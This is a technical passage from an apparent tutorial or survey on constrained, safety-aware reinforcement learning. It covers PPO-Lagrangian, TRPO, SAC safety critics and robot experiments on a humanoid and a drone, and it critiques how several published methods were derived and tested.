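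$$(1-\alpha h)^t\, v_0 + \big(1-(1-\alpha h)^t\big)\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c = \zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{(\sqrt d\,\tilde\zeta + \varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - L h)}.$$

The shortfall therefore never exceeds the margin $\bar c$ during training if the initial policy is safe, and decays towards that margin if it is unsafe. Tightening the limit by $\bar c$ in advance would restore exact safety. Mestres and colleagues also prove that the algorithm repeatedly comes close to a KKT point. How close depends on the biases and the number of episodes per update.

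These results are stronger in form than those for primal-dual methods because they apply to every policy during training, not just to the average. However, the guarantees are weak at the settings used for the robots. For the humanoid, $\alpha$ was 0.00002 and $h$ was 0.5, so the guaranteed decay is 0.001% per update. The squatting policy had about 6,000 updates, which would shrink the bound on an initial violation by only 6%. The small $\alpha$ also multiplies the squared gradient error in $\bar c$ by at least 25,000.

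The theorem also requires an impractical number of episodes. For the squatting policy, which has more than 160,000 parameters, it requires about 800 million episodes per update if each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, the allowance for sampling error is 0.1, and the guarantee should hold with 94% probability over the 6,000 updates. The experiments used short segments from 4,096 parallel simulations. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not meet the conditions on episodes and step sizes.

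### The robot experiments

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for two robots in simulation and ran them on the real machines without further training. In every task, the reward step was an ordinary PPO update. The learner kept that step if it satisfied the safety condition. Otherwise, the learner replaced it with the solution of the small optimization problem and shortened the step if the policy would have changed too much.

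The first robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid, which learned three skills:

- **Walking.** The base of the robot had to stay at least 0.67 metres high, its tilt had to stay within fixed limits, and its centre of pressure had to stay within the area supported by its feet.
- **Squatting.** The robot imitated a recorded human motion while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres high.
- **Crawling.** The robot imitated another recorded motion while keeping its base and head below 0.2 metres. Training started with a limit of 0.3 metres and gradually lowered it.

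The simulations varied the friction, pushed the robot and added errors to its sensor readings, so the policies would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world. Across five training runs, the walking policy violated the constraints much less often than one trained with plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. The new method learned to squat and crawl while respecting the height limits, and plain PPO did not.

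The squatting task had the broadest comparison. The new method was safer than CPO and performed better. It was also safer than PPO with a primal-dual multiplier and performed about equally well. PPO with a fixed penalty was about as safe as the new method and performed about as well when the penalty had a suitable weight. Mestres and colleagues argue that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it in advance. They tried several weights for the fixed penalty but listed only one configuration each for the multiplier and CPO baselines, so better tuning of those two might have narrowed their gaps with the new method.

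The second robot was a small Crazyflie drone, which had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds. Some obstacles in its arena moved at random and others flew towards it. The plain PPO baseline already included penalties for collisions and for being, or being about to be, too close to an obstacle or the edge of the arena. The new method kept the violation rate low throughout training at a similar task return, while PPO achieved a higher return by being less safe. Raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

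Mestres and colleagues note that their method has no penalty weight and that its parameters needed little tuning for the drone. However, $\alpha$ was 5,000 times larger for the drone (0.1) than for the humanoid (0.00002), so it may need some of the tuning that a penalty weight would have needed.

The real drone kept away from obstacles and stayed within the arena, and the humanoid's skills also transferred to the real robot. These demonstrations show that the policies can transfer to hardware, but they did not measure violation rates, so how often the policies fail there is unknown.

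All these policies used the cumulative substitute because the whole-episode indicator tended to stall learning. The short training segments would make the indicator's signal even sparser, since without early endings only about 2% to 6% of them would contain the end of an episode, when the indicator becomes known. A first-violation cost would avoid this problem, but Mestres and colleagues did not test one.

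## Adding the safety term to on-policy learners

REINFORCE, TRPO and PPO learn from data that the current policy has just collected, as the safety gradient formula assumes, so adding a safety term to any of them takes little code. REINFORCE follows the combined reward and safety gradient directly. TRPO changes the gradient's direction and length. PPO takes several hundred small steps, and at most the first follows the gradient exactly.

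Code for these learners usually represents safety as a cost, where lower is safer, so the safety term is $-\lambda$ times the cost gradient.

### REINFORCE and TRPO

In REINFORCE, the engineer adds the two gradients. Both are sums of the same scores, so it is enough to add the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Big[(G^{\text{rew}}_t - b^{\text{rew}}) - \lambda\,(G^{\text{cost}}_t - b^{\text{cost}})\Big].$$

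Here $G_t$ is the total reward or cost that follows the action, and $b$ is a baseline. At the fork, with $\theta = 0$ and $\lambda = 30$, a clean shortcut trip contributes ½ × (2 + 3) = 2.5, a detour contributes −½ × (−2 + 3) = −0.5, and a scraped trip contributes ½ × (2 − 27) = −12.5. The average over 40 clean shortcut trips, 50 detours and 10 scraped trips is −0.5, which equals $\nabla J + 30\,\nabla C$. The estimate is unbiased, but the few scraped trips supply most of the push towards safety.

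TRPO looks for the best step that changes the action probabilities by no more than a set amount. With $g = \nabla J + \lambda \nabla C$, its step is

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta_{\text{KL}}}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities, and $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. $g$ must include the safety term before it is multiplied by $F^{-1}$. Adding a raw safety gradient to a finished TRPO step would combine two vectors with different scales and bypass the KL limit. TRPO shortens a step that fails its final checks, and those checks must also use the combined objective.

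The square root fixes the length of the step, so $\lambda$ affects only its direction. At the fork, with a KL limit of 0.01, TRPO changes $\theta$ by 0.28 whatever the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 19$ it raises the probability of the shortcut from 50% to 57%, and with $\lambda = 21$ it lowers it to 43%. Dividing $g$ by $1+\lambda$ therefore does not change the step.

### What remains of TRPO's guarantee

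TRPO rests on a lower bound for the improvement from one policy to the next, which Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, restate. For a fixed multiplier, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is an ordinary reward, so the bound still holds with the combined advantage $A = A_{\text{rew}} - \lambda A_{\text{cost}}$:

$$L(\pi') \ge L(\pi) + \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) - \frac{4\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|.$$

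$L$ is the discounted Lagrangian, $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted expected number of visits to state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state.

The bound applies only to the Lagrangian. With $\lambda = 20$, an update that raises the return by 3 and the expected cost by 0.1 improves the Lagrangian by 1, although it makes the policy less safe. The guarantee also holds only while $\lambda$ is fixed, because changing $\lambda$ changes the objective.

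Even for the Lagrangian, the bound guarantees no improvement at common settings. With a discount of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term is 396 times the largest advantage, while the sum before it is at most about 14 times the largest advantage. The bound can guarantee improvement only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00001. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues also prove a version without discounting, which would suit a first-violation cost better, but its last term is 40,000 times the largest advantage for episodes of 1,000 steps.

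A separate bound limits how far the actual change in cost can differ from the change predicted from the old data. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) restates it from the work on CPO. The bound applies to any two policies, so it still holds when a safety term is added, but it doesn't guarantee that the cost will fall. It is also loose: if the new policy's average cost advantage reaches 0.01 in the worst state, the bound allows the prediction to be off by 14 at the settings above, more than half of the commonly used cost limit of 25.

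### PPO with a cost critic

PPO replaces the natural gradient with a simpler objective. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely, the objective stops rewarding a further increase.

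PPO-Lagrangian puts the combined advantage into this objective. The pseudocode below follows the order of steps in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and includes an optional early stop.

```
repeat:
    collect a batch with the current policy; store log-probabilities
    mean_cost = average total cost of recent complete episodes
    lam = max(0, lam + lam_rate * (mean_cost - limit))

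    A_rew  = advantages from rewards and the reward critic
    A_cost = advantages from costs and the cost critic
    A = (A_rew - lam * A_cost) / (1 + lam)

    for each pass over the batch:
        for each minibatch:
            rho = exp(new log-probability - stored log-probability)
            loss = -mean(min(rho * A, clip(rho, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A))
            take a gradient step on the policy loss
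            fit both critics to their targets
        stop early if the policy has changed too much
```

For a probabilistic constraint, the engineer uses the first-violation cost, gives the policy and both critics the safe-so-far flag, and sets `limit` to the permitted violation probability. The number of recent episodes used to estimate this probability matters a great deal, because a batch of 2,048 steps contains only about two complete 1,000-step episodes, and an estimate from one batch would usually be 0, ½ or 1.

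The cost limit drops out of the policy step, as it did from the Lagrangian gradient. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, explains that the limit is a constant and so has an advantage of zero. This assumes a fixed episode length. If the engineer instead spreads the limit over the episode as a small bonus at each step, a policy can collect more bonus by making episodes longer.

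Dividing by $1+\lambda$ limits the size of the policy step, as in the PID methods. The division matters less when the code later rescales the combined advantage to unit variance, because the rescaling cancels it.

FSRL, another open-source library, rescales each advantage separately by default, which changes the meaning of the multiplier. At the fork, the correct multiplier for the best permitted policy would then be about 2.5 instead of 20, and it would change with the policy. Also, when a batch has no violations, its cost advantages consist only of critic error. Rescaling makes that error as large as the reward signal, and the multiplier then amplifies it.

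OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while a small one can lead to violations. *RECREG* (2026) tests PPO-Lagrangian on the Atari game Seaquest with initial multipliers of 10 and 100, a learning rate of 0.01 and a cost limit of 1. With the update above, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so even from 10 it would need at least 1,000 updates to reach zero.

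Published formulas can contain sign errors. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) gives the PPO-Lagrangian objective with a plus sign before the cost term, which would reward cost. Raising $\lambda$ should make costly actions less likely, and checking this catches such errors.

### Where PPO departs from the safety gradient

At the start of an update, $\rho$ is 1 for every action, so the gradient of PPO's objective is the score times the advantage, and the first minibatch step follows an estimate of the Lagrangian gradient. Zhang, Vuong and Ross use batches of 2,048 environment steps, minibatches of 64 and ten passes, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch. The other 319 gradient steps start from a policy that did not collect the data. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for the changed probability of an action in a given state, but not for how often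 the robot now reaches that state. If the early steps lead the warehouse robot to enter the narrow aisle more often, the later steps still weight the aisle by how often it appeared in the old data.

The advantages are estimates too. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends observed outcomes with the critic's predictions. With a discount of 0.99 and the usual GAE parameter of 0.95, a violation 50 steps after an action directly enters that action's advantage with a weight of only 5%. The rest of its effect has to come from the critic's predictions, so if the cost critic fails to predict delayed harm, the policy gets little signal to avoid it.

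PPO also omits the factor $\gamma^t$, which multiplies the update for step $t$ in the exact gradient of a discounted objective. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues point out that most implementations omit this factor but still use a discounted critic, and that it is not yet known what such an update optimizes.

Omitting the factor $\gamma^t$ can help with safety. In the earlier 20-step example, the true gradient of the safety probability is −0.132. With a cost discount of 0.9 and an exact critic for the first-violation cost, the theoretically correct discounted gradient is only −0.062, because late violations get very little weight. Without $\gamma^t$, the result is −0.138, close to the true gradient. This works because the risky action causes harm immediately. If the harm came ten steps later, the discounted critic would shrink the action's contribution to the gradient to about a third, and omitting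 $\gamma^t$ would not restore it.

A cost critic without discounting would avoid this, but experiments by Zhang, Laroche and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to train for reasons beyond the noise of longer sums. They tested PPO on simulated robots with discounts from 0.95 to 1 and 30 runs per setting. The best discount was always below 1, and a discount of 1 usually reduced performance. With a discount of 1, giving the critic extra samples of possible next states significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks, which suggests that its predictions generalized poorly to states outside its training data. These experiments used rewards, so a cost critic may behave differently. *RECREG* uses cost discounts between 0.9 and 0.99, which may make the critic easier to train but weaken its response to delayed harm.

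### Clipping one advantage or two

PPO-Lagrangian can clip the combined advantage, as in the pseudocode, or clip reward and cost separately. The separate version maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A_{\text{rew}},\, \text{clip}(\rho) A_{\text{rew}}\big) - \lambda \max\big(\rho A_{\text{cost}},\, \text{clip}(\rho) A_{\text{cost}}\big).$$

The minimum makes the estimate of reward pessimistic, and the maximum does the same for cost.

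Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 1. The combined advantage is 0.2, so the action should become more likely. Suppose also that its ratio has reached 1.25 during the update, above the upper limit of 1.2.

With combined clipping, the objective is the smaller of 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 and 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The smaller value, 0.24, does not depend on $\rho$, so the gradient is zero. With separate clipping, the reward term is the smaller of 1.25 and 1.2, which also gives no gradient. But the cost term is the larger of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.00 and 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The larger value still depends on $\rho$, so the cost term pushes the action's probability down with a slope of −0.8, even though the action's combined advantage is positive.

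This push ends when the ratio falls to 1.2. Below 1.2, the reward term becomes active again and the slope is +0.2. Separate clipping therefore returns the ratio to the edge of the permitted range, while combined clipping leaves it just outside unless other samples move it.

Separate clipping can also work against safety. With $\lambda = 2$, the combined advantage is −0.6, so the action should become less likely. But if the ratio has dropped to 0.75, separate clipping removes the cost term's gradient and keeps the reward term's, which pushes the probability back up.

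FSRL clips only the reward term, so its cost term can keep lowering an action's probability without limit. To restrain this, FSRL relies on ending the update early once the KL divergence in a pass over the data exceeds a threshold. The table gives the slope of each objective with respect to $\rho$ in the example, before any division by $1+\lambda$.

| Design | $\lambda=1$, ratio 1 | $\lambda=1$, ratio 1.25 | $\lambda=2$, ratio 0.75 |
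|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the combined advantage | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip reward and cost separately | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Clip only the reward | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Combined and separate clipping differ only when the reward and cost advantages have the same sign, meaning the action brings more reward and more cost than average, or less of both.

Combined clipping suits an ordinary multiplier. It uses each action's net value, as PPO does with any reward, and requires changing only one function. OmniSafe and *SoNIC* use it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also uses it, with costs learned from human preferences. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it with several costs derived from logical rules, each with its own multiplier.

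Separate clipping is useful when the penalty is a curved function of the expected cost. The learner must then estimate the total cost before applying the function, so it can't include the cost in each action's advantage in advance. Two recent methods use separate clipping.

### Tests of PPO with a safety term

In 2020, Zhang, Vuong and Ross credited PPO-Lagrangian to two papers from the previous year, including Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and wrote that its performance "deteriorates drastically" on harder tasks. On a humanoid task with a speed limit, it scored 471, while TRPO-Lagrangian scored 4,062 and their own method, FOCOPS, 4,530. FOCOPS also combines the two advantages, but it limits policy changes with a KL penalty instead of clipping.

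PPO-Lagrangian's reward was weak in that task, but its average cost of 18.9 was below the limit of 20.1. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward but exceeded its cost limit in four of the six speed-limited tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it was 8.5% over.

PPO-Lagrangian did better on another humanoid task, running in a circle. It scored 1,025, close to FOCOPS (1,106) and well above CPO (671). That experiment used batches of 50,000 steps instead of 2,048. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that the earlier failure depended on the setup.

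Hazra and colleagues' method, IP3O (incrementally penalized PPO), has no multiplier that changes during training. It clips the two terms separately and passes the estimated excess cost $x$ through a smooth penalty, with a fixed factor $\eta$ of 20:

$$\text{penalty}(x) = \begin{cases} \eta\,x & x \ge 0,\\ \eta\,\alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x < 0.\end{cases}$$

The weight on safety is 20 when the policy exceeds the cost limit and shrinks as the cost falls below it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight is 2.7 at one unit below the limit and almost zero at five units below, so training still favors a small margin. The formula in Hazra et al. takes the minimum and maximum of the ratios alone, which clips on the wrong side when the advantage is negative. Comparing the products of ratio and advantage, as PPO does, corrects this.

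They state that the penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem if $\eta$ is at least the optimal multiplier. The fork is a counterexample. With $\eta = 40$, twice the optimal multiplier, and $\alpha = 0.05$, the best policy takes the shortcut on 7.7% of trips and earns 6.3, although it could take it on 25% and earn 7. They acknowledge in their appendix that the penalty restricts the achievable reward.

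Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight constrained methods on three sets of simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25, and presented the scores as graphs. IP3O had the lowest violations overall in the velocity-limited tasks and in Bullet-Safety-Gym. In Safety Gymnasium, its violations were slightly above the best method's. They used a different $\alpha$ for each set, from 0.1 to 1. In Safety Gymnasium, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 brought high rewards but frequent violations, so IP3O requires tuning $\alpha$ instead of a multiplier.

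*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the multiplier, clips the reward and cost terms separately, and adds a quadratic penalty. A variant with "momentum" also raises the multiplier when the cost is increasing, like the derivative term of a PID controller. In the paper's theory, the penalty squares the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, but in the printed update it squares the clipped cost term instead. That term averages zero at the start of each update, even for a policy far over the limit, so the penalty only resists increases in cost during the update. The theory also requires a large enough penalty coefficient, but the experiments set the coefficient equal to the multiplier's small learning rate. When the coefficient was 50 or 100 times larger, the policy violated some of its limits.

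They tested the method on four simulated robots. The table shows the average return over the last 100 training iterations.

| Task | Plain PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 596.4 | 597.4 | 597.2 | 597.7 |
| Cart and double pendulum | 577.3 | 575.3 | 576.3 | 577.3 |
| Robot arm | 18.5 | 18.7 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 27.6 |

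The paper reports that PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-EAL with momentum both met the safety limits in all four tasks. Their returns differ by less than 2% in three of them. In the robot arm task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was much lower, but plain PPO did just as badly without a safety constraint. The constraint therefore can't explain the low return.

The results for the four-legged robot come from one random seed. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL with momentum met all limits in two runs, narrowly missed in one and failed in two. Without momentum, it met them in one, narrowly missed in one and failed in three. Ding and colleagues did not repeat PPO-Lagrangian with the other seeds. Neither they nor Hazra and colleagues compared their method with an otherwise identical one that clips the combined advantage, so the experiments don't show which form of clipping works better.

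Ding and colleagues also trained policies in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, then tested them on a real robot arm. In 20 trials, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% and plain PPO in 30%. In the successful trials, the average peak force was 53.4 newtons with plain PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with PPO-EAL plus momentum. They did not try PPO-Lagrangian on the real arm, so the improvement may come from having a constraint at all. The force limit in training was 15 newtons, and the constraint allowed the robot to exceed it in 0.2% of time steps. The average peaks with both versions of PPO-EAL were above that limit, so most of their successful trials probably exceeded it at least once.

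## Adding the safety term to off-policy learners

Off-policy learners such as DDPG, TD3 and SAC store each step in a replay buffer and train on it many times, so they usually need much less new experience than PPO. Chen and colleagues' estimator cannot use this data directly, because it averages over whole episodes from the current policy, while the buffer holds single steps from thousands of earlier policies. The deterministic policies of DDPG and TD3 also have no score function. These learners need a critic that predicts safety, and they improve the policy using that critic's derivative with respect to the action.

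### Why reweighting old episodes is not enough

The probability-ratio weights that corrected the safety gradient at the fork become unreliable over long episodes, because small differences between policies compound at each step. Suppose the stored episodes in the 20-step example come from an earlier policy that took the risky action 30% of the time, while the current policy takes it 20% of the time. Each risky action multiplies the weight by 0.67 and each cautious one by 1.14. An episode with two risky actions has a weight of 4.9, and one with ten has a weight of 0.07.

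The table extends the example to longer episodes. The last column shows 100 divided by the average squared weight. This quotient is a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample contains.

| Steps per episode | Median weight | Fresh episodes that 100 old ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 39 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The average weight is 1 in every row, but at 200 steps most of that average comes from a few very rare episodes with enormous weights.

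In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés use such weights with the robust safe gradient flow. They prove that the weighted estimates are unbiased, but their bounds on the variance of these estimates grow exponentially with episode length. By these bounds, adding 100 old episodes to 100 fresh ones improves the guaranteed accuracy only if no old episode can have a weight above 1.73. In a 51-step episode, this limit allows each action to be only about 1% more likely under the current policy than under the old one.

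Their experiments used data that was only one update old. In a navigation task with a horizon of 50 steps, each update combined 100 fresh episodes with 100 from the preceding policy. In a cart-pole task with a horizon of 200, the learner made two updates from each set of 30 episodes, so only the second was off-policy. Averaged over five runs, both the on-policy and off-policy versions outperformed CPO. In the navigation task, reusing old episodes helped little without clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. With clipping, the off-policy version needed fewer iterations than the on-policy one.

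Clipping introduces bias, which is small only if the old and new policies are similar. When the old trips at the fork come from a policy that took the shortcut 80% of the time, the correct weights are 0.625 for shortcuts and 2.5 for detours. Clipping them to 0.8 and 1.2 gives a safety gradient of +0.14 instead of −0.05, so the update would again make the robot less safe. The results therefore support reusing very recent episodes, but not training on a large buffer this way.

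### A critic for the probability of staying safe

A critic avoids the product of ratios because it learns from one step at a time. As before, let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that all states after step $t$ are safe, given the current state and action. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value at one step in terms of the value at the next:

$$q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-u_{t+1})\;q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big], \qquad q_T = 1.$$

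The next state must be safe, and the episode must then stay safe until the end. The equation holds for any action $a$, regardless of which policy chose it, so a stored step remains valid training data without an importance weight. The learner takes the state, action and outcome from the buffer, and only the next action, $a_{t+1}$, has to come from the current policy.

The equation has no discount. Multiplying the right side by 0.99 would give a perfectly safe 200-step episode a predicted safety of 13%. An engineer who needs a discount can instead train a critic for the first-violation cost, because discounting that cost does not make a safe policy look unsafe. The undiscounted value of this cost is $1-q$ while the episode is safe.

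The critic's input must include the remaining time. In the 20-step example, the correct value for the cautious action is 0.83 at the first step and 1 at the last, although nothing else about the state has changed. Leaving out the time causes even larger errors if the code treats the end of the episode as an interruption and continues to use the critic's prediction there. Any constant risk per step then eventually leads to a violation, so the solution of the equation becomes zero for every action.

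Some constraints also require a record of the past. Probabilistic constraints need the safe-so-far flag, percentile constraints need the remaining budget, and windowed constraints need the number of safe steps since the last violation. A limit on expected cumulative cost needs no such record.

### The gradient for deterministic policies

Let $\mu_\theta(s)$ be the action that a deterministic policy takes in state $s$. Applying the chain rule at each step, with the same repeated substitution as in the derivation of SPG-REINFORCE, gives

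$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f_t\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s_t)\;\nabla_a q_t(s_t,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s_t)}\Big].$$

The formula replaces the score with the product of two derivatives. One measures how the parameters change the action, and the other measures how the action changes the probability of staying safe. Suppose the action is the warehouse robot's speed, and each extra metre per second lowers the probability of a safe trip by 0.2. If raising a parameter by one unit increases the speed by 0.5 metres per second, that step contributes −0.1 to the safety gradient.

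The formula requires $q_t$ to be smooth in the action. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, each action leads to certain safety or certain failure, so $q_t$ jumps between 0 and 1 and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A neural network still produces a slope near the jump, but that slope depends on how the network fits the data. Noise in the actions or the environment makes the true probability smooth. A graded cost, such as one based on the distance to an obstacle, can also provide a usable slope.

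SAC's policy is random, but it computes each action as a differentiable function of the state and some random noise, so it can use the same derivative. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, write its policy loss with a cumulative cost critic as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q^{\text{rew}}_i(s,a) + \lambda\,Q^{\text{cost}}(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term rewards randomness, with a weight $\alpha$ called the temperature. To use a probabilistic constraint instead, an engineer replaces the last term with $-\lambda f_t q_t(s,a)$:

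```
store (s, a, reward, unsafe_next, s_next, last_step)
    # s includes the remaining time and the safe-so-far flag

for each gradient step:
    sample a batch from the buffer
    a_next = action of the current policy in s_next
    future = 1 if last_step else q_slow(s_next, a_next)
    fit q(s, a) to (1 - unsafe_next) * future
    fit the reward critics as usual

    a_new = action of the current policy in s
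    loss = mean(alpha * log_prob(a_new) - Q_rew(s, a_new)
                - lam * flag * q(s, a_new))
    take a gradient step on the policy loss

after each new episode:
    lam = max(0, lam + lam_rate * (required_safety - was_safe))
```

Here `q_slow` is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which stabilizes training. DDPG and TD3 omit the `alpha` term. The policy update averages over states in the buffer, not the states the current policy visits, so it only approximates the safety gradient. These learners approximate the reward gradient in the same way.

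The studies below test this way of updating the policy, but not the safety-probability critic itself. They instead use critics for cumulative cost, which have the same structure.

### Critics that underestimate cost

Off-policy cost critics tend to underestimate cost because the policy is trained to choose actions with low predicted cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates averages 9, and with ten such actions the lowest averages about 8. These low estimates then become training targets for earlier steps, so the error can spread and grow. For the same reason, a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe overestimates it.

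*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared the critic's cost predictions in SAC with an ordinary multiplier against the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. In two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy often violated the limit.

They also explain why such errors do more harm in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still rank the actions correctly, but a cost critic needs accurate values if the learner compares its estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 23, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

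One remedy is to update the multiplier from measured episode costs, as the pseudocode does. Otherwise the engineer must also adjust the limit for the critic's discount. With 1,000 steps and a discount of 0.99, a total cost of 25 spread evenly over the episode has a discounted value of only about 2.5. Liu and colleagues' printed formula compares the discounted estimate directly with the limit, which was 25 by default. Under that formula, the multiplier would rise only when about a quarter of all steps were unsafe. Their measured costs were far lower, so their code presumably differs from the formula.

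Measured costs correct the multiplier, but the policy still follows the critic's slope. Wu and colleagues therefore train several cost critics from different starting weights and use a deliberately high estimate:

$$Q^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}(Q_1,\dots,Q_E) + k\cdot\text{standard deviation}(Q_1,\dots,Q_E).$$

If four critics predict costs of 20, 22, 24 and 30, their mean is 24, but with $k = 0.5$ the estimate is 25.9, which is above a limit of 25. The policy therefore avoids actions whose cost is uncertain. The full method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), also adds a quadratic penalty on violations.

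In tests on navigation and speed-limited locomotion tasks, with six runs per task, CAL learned faster than three off-policy alternatives and matched the rewards of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. With $k = 0$, CAL never learned to satisfy the constraint in PointButton2 or CarButton1, but setting $k$ too high reduced the reward. Without the quadratic penalty, reward and cost oscillated severely. The penalty coefficient needed tuning and was 10 in most tasks, 100 in Ant, and 1,000 in HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

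CAL also made 20 policy updates per environment step in most tasks, more than the alternatives made by default. The alternatives earned higher rewards when Wu and colleagues gave them more updates, but they didn't satisfy the constraints any better, so extra updates on the same data don't correct a biased cost critic.

Another test of CAL ran for four weeks on an advertising platform, where the bidding policy had to meet each advertiser's target return on investment and could change only once a week. The main benefit was higher revenue. In the last week, CAL brought in 2.4 times the payments of the best alternative and had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for that alternative.

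An ensemble can still underestimate cost. Early in training on PointButton2, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costs in that task. Critics trained on few violations can all predict almost no cost, and their standard deviation is then small. A first-violation cost is at least as rare, so an engineer who uses one should compare the critic's predictions with the outcomes of fresh episodes. Copying the reward code can also make the cost estimate too low, because SAC and TD3 take the smaller of two reward estimates to avoid optimism, while a cautious cost estimate must take the larger one.

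*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds the same problem beyond off-policy learners, in CPO and PID-controlled multipliers, especially in high-cost regions. It proposes storing those regions in memory and adding an extra cost there. Similar remedies exist for offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed dataset and cannot correct its critic with new experience. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also uses an ensemble's upper estimate, while *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to assign at least a minimum cost to unsafe or unfamiliar actions.

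### Old multipliers in the replay buffer

The simplest way to add safety to an existing learner is to change its reward. Chen and Paternain's windowed method does this, and its pseudocode stores each reward with the safety bonus, weighted by a multiplier, already added. This causes little trouble with PPO, which discards its data after each update, but TD3 and SAC reuse old data, so they would train on rewards computed with outdated multipliers.

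If the multiplier rises steadily from 0 to 10 while the buffer keeps all the data, the average stored bonus reflects a multiplier of about 5, so the policy trains with only half the intended weight on safety. If the multiplier later falls, the policy can stay too cautious for a long time. This delay adds to the one that already makes multipliers cycle.

In practice, a replay buffer can hold a whole training run. Chen and Paternain's runs had about 600,000 steps each, so a buffer of one million steps, the size that Liu and colleagues used, would keep all the data from the start of training, when the multiplier was zero. Chen and Paternain's windowed runs missed the safety target with PPO as well as with TD3, so the results don't show how much the old multipliers contributed to the miss with TD3.

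An engineer can detect this fault by changing the multiplier sharply and recording how soon the policy responds. To avoid it, the engineer should store the reward and the cost separately in the buffer, as both CAL and SGPC do. The code could then compute the combined reward each time it samples a step, but a single critic would still have to relearn its values whenever the multiplier changed. With separate reward and cost critics, the multiplier appears only in the policy loss, so a change takes effect at the next policy update.

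### SAC's entropy bonus

SAC's entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for being random. It can also keep the policy taking risky actions after it has learned that they are risky. Without the bonus, a fixed safety weight of 25 would make the robot always choose the detour at the fork. At a temperature of 1, the best policy takes the shortcut on 27% of trips, and this rises to 45% at a temperature of 5.

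An adjustable multiplier can compensate for the entropy bonus. For the robot to take the shortcut on a quarter of its trips again, the multiplier must rise from 20 to about 25.5 with a temperature of 1, or 47.5 with a temperature of 5. The bonus also reduces the cycling, because it gives each value of the multiplier a single best policy.

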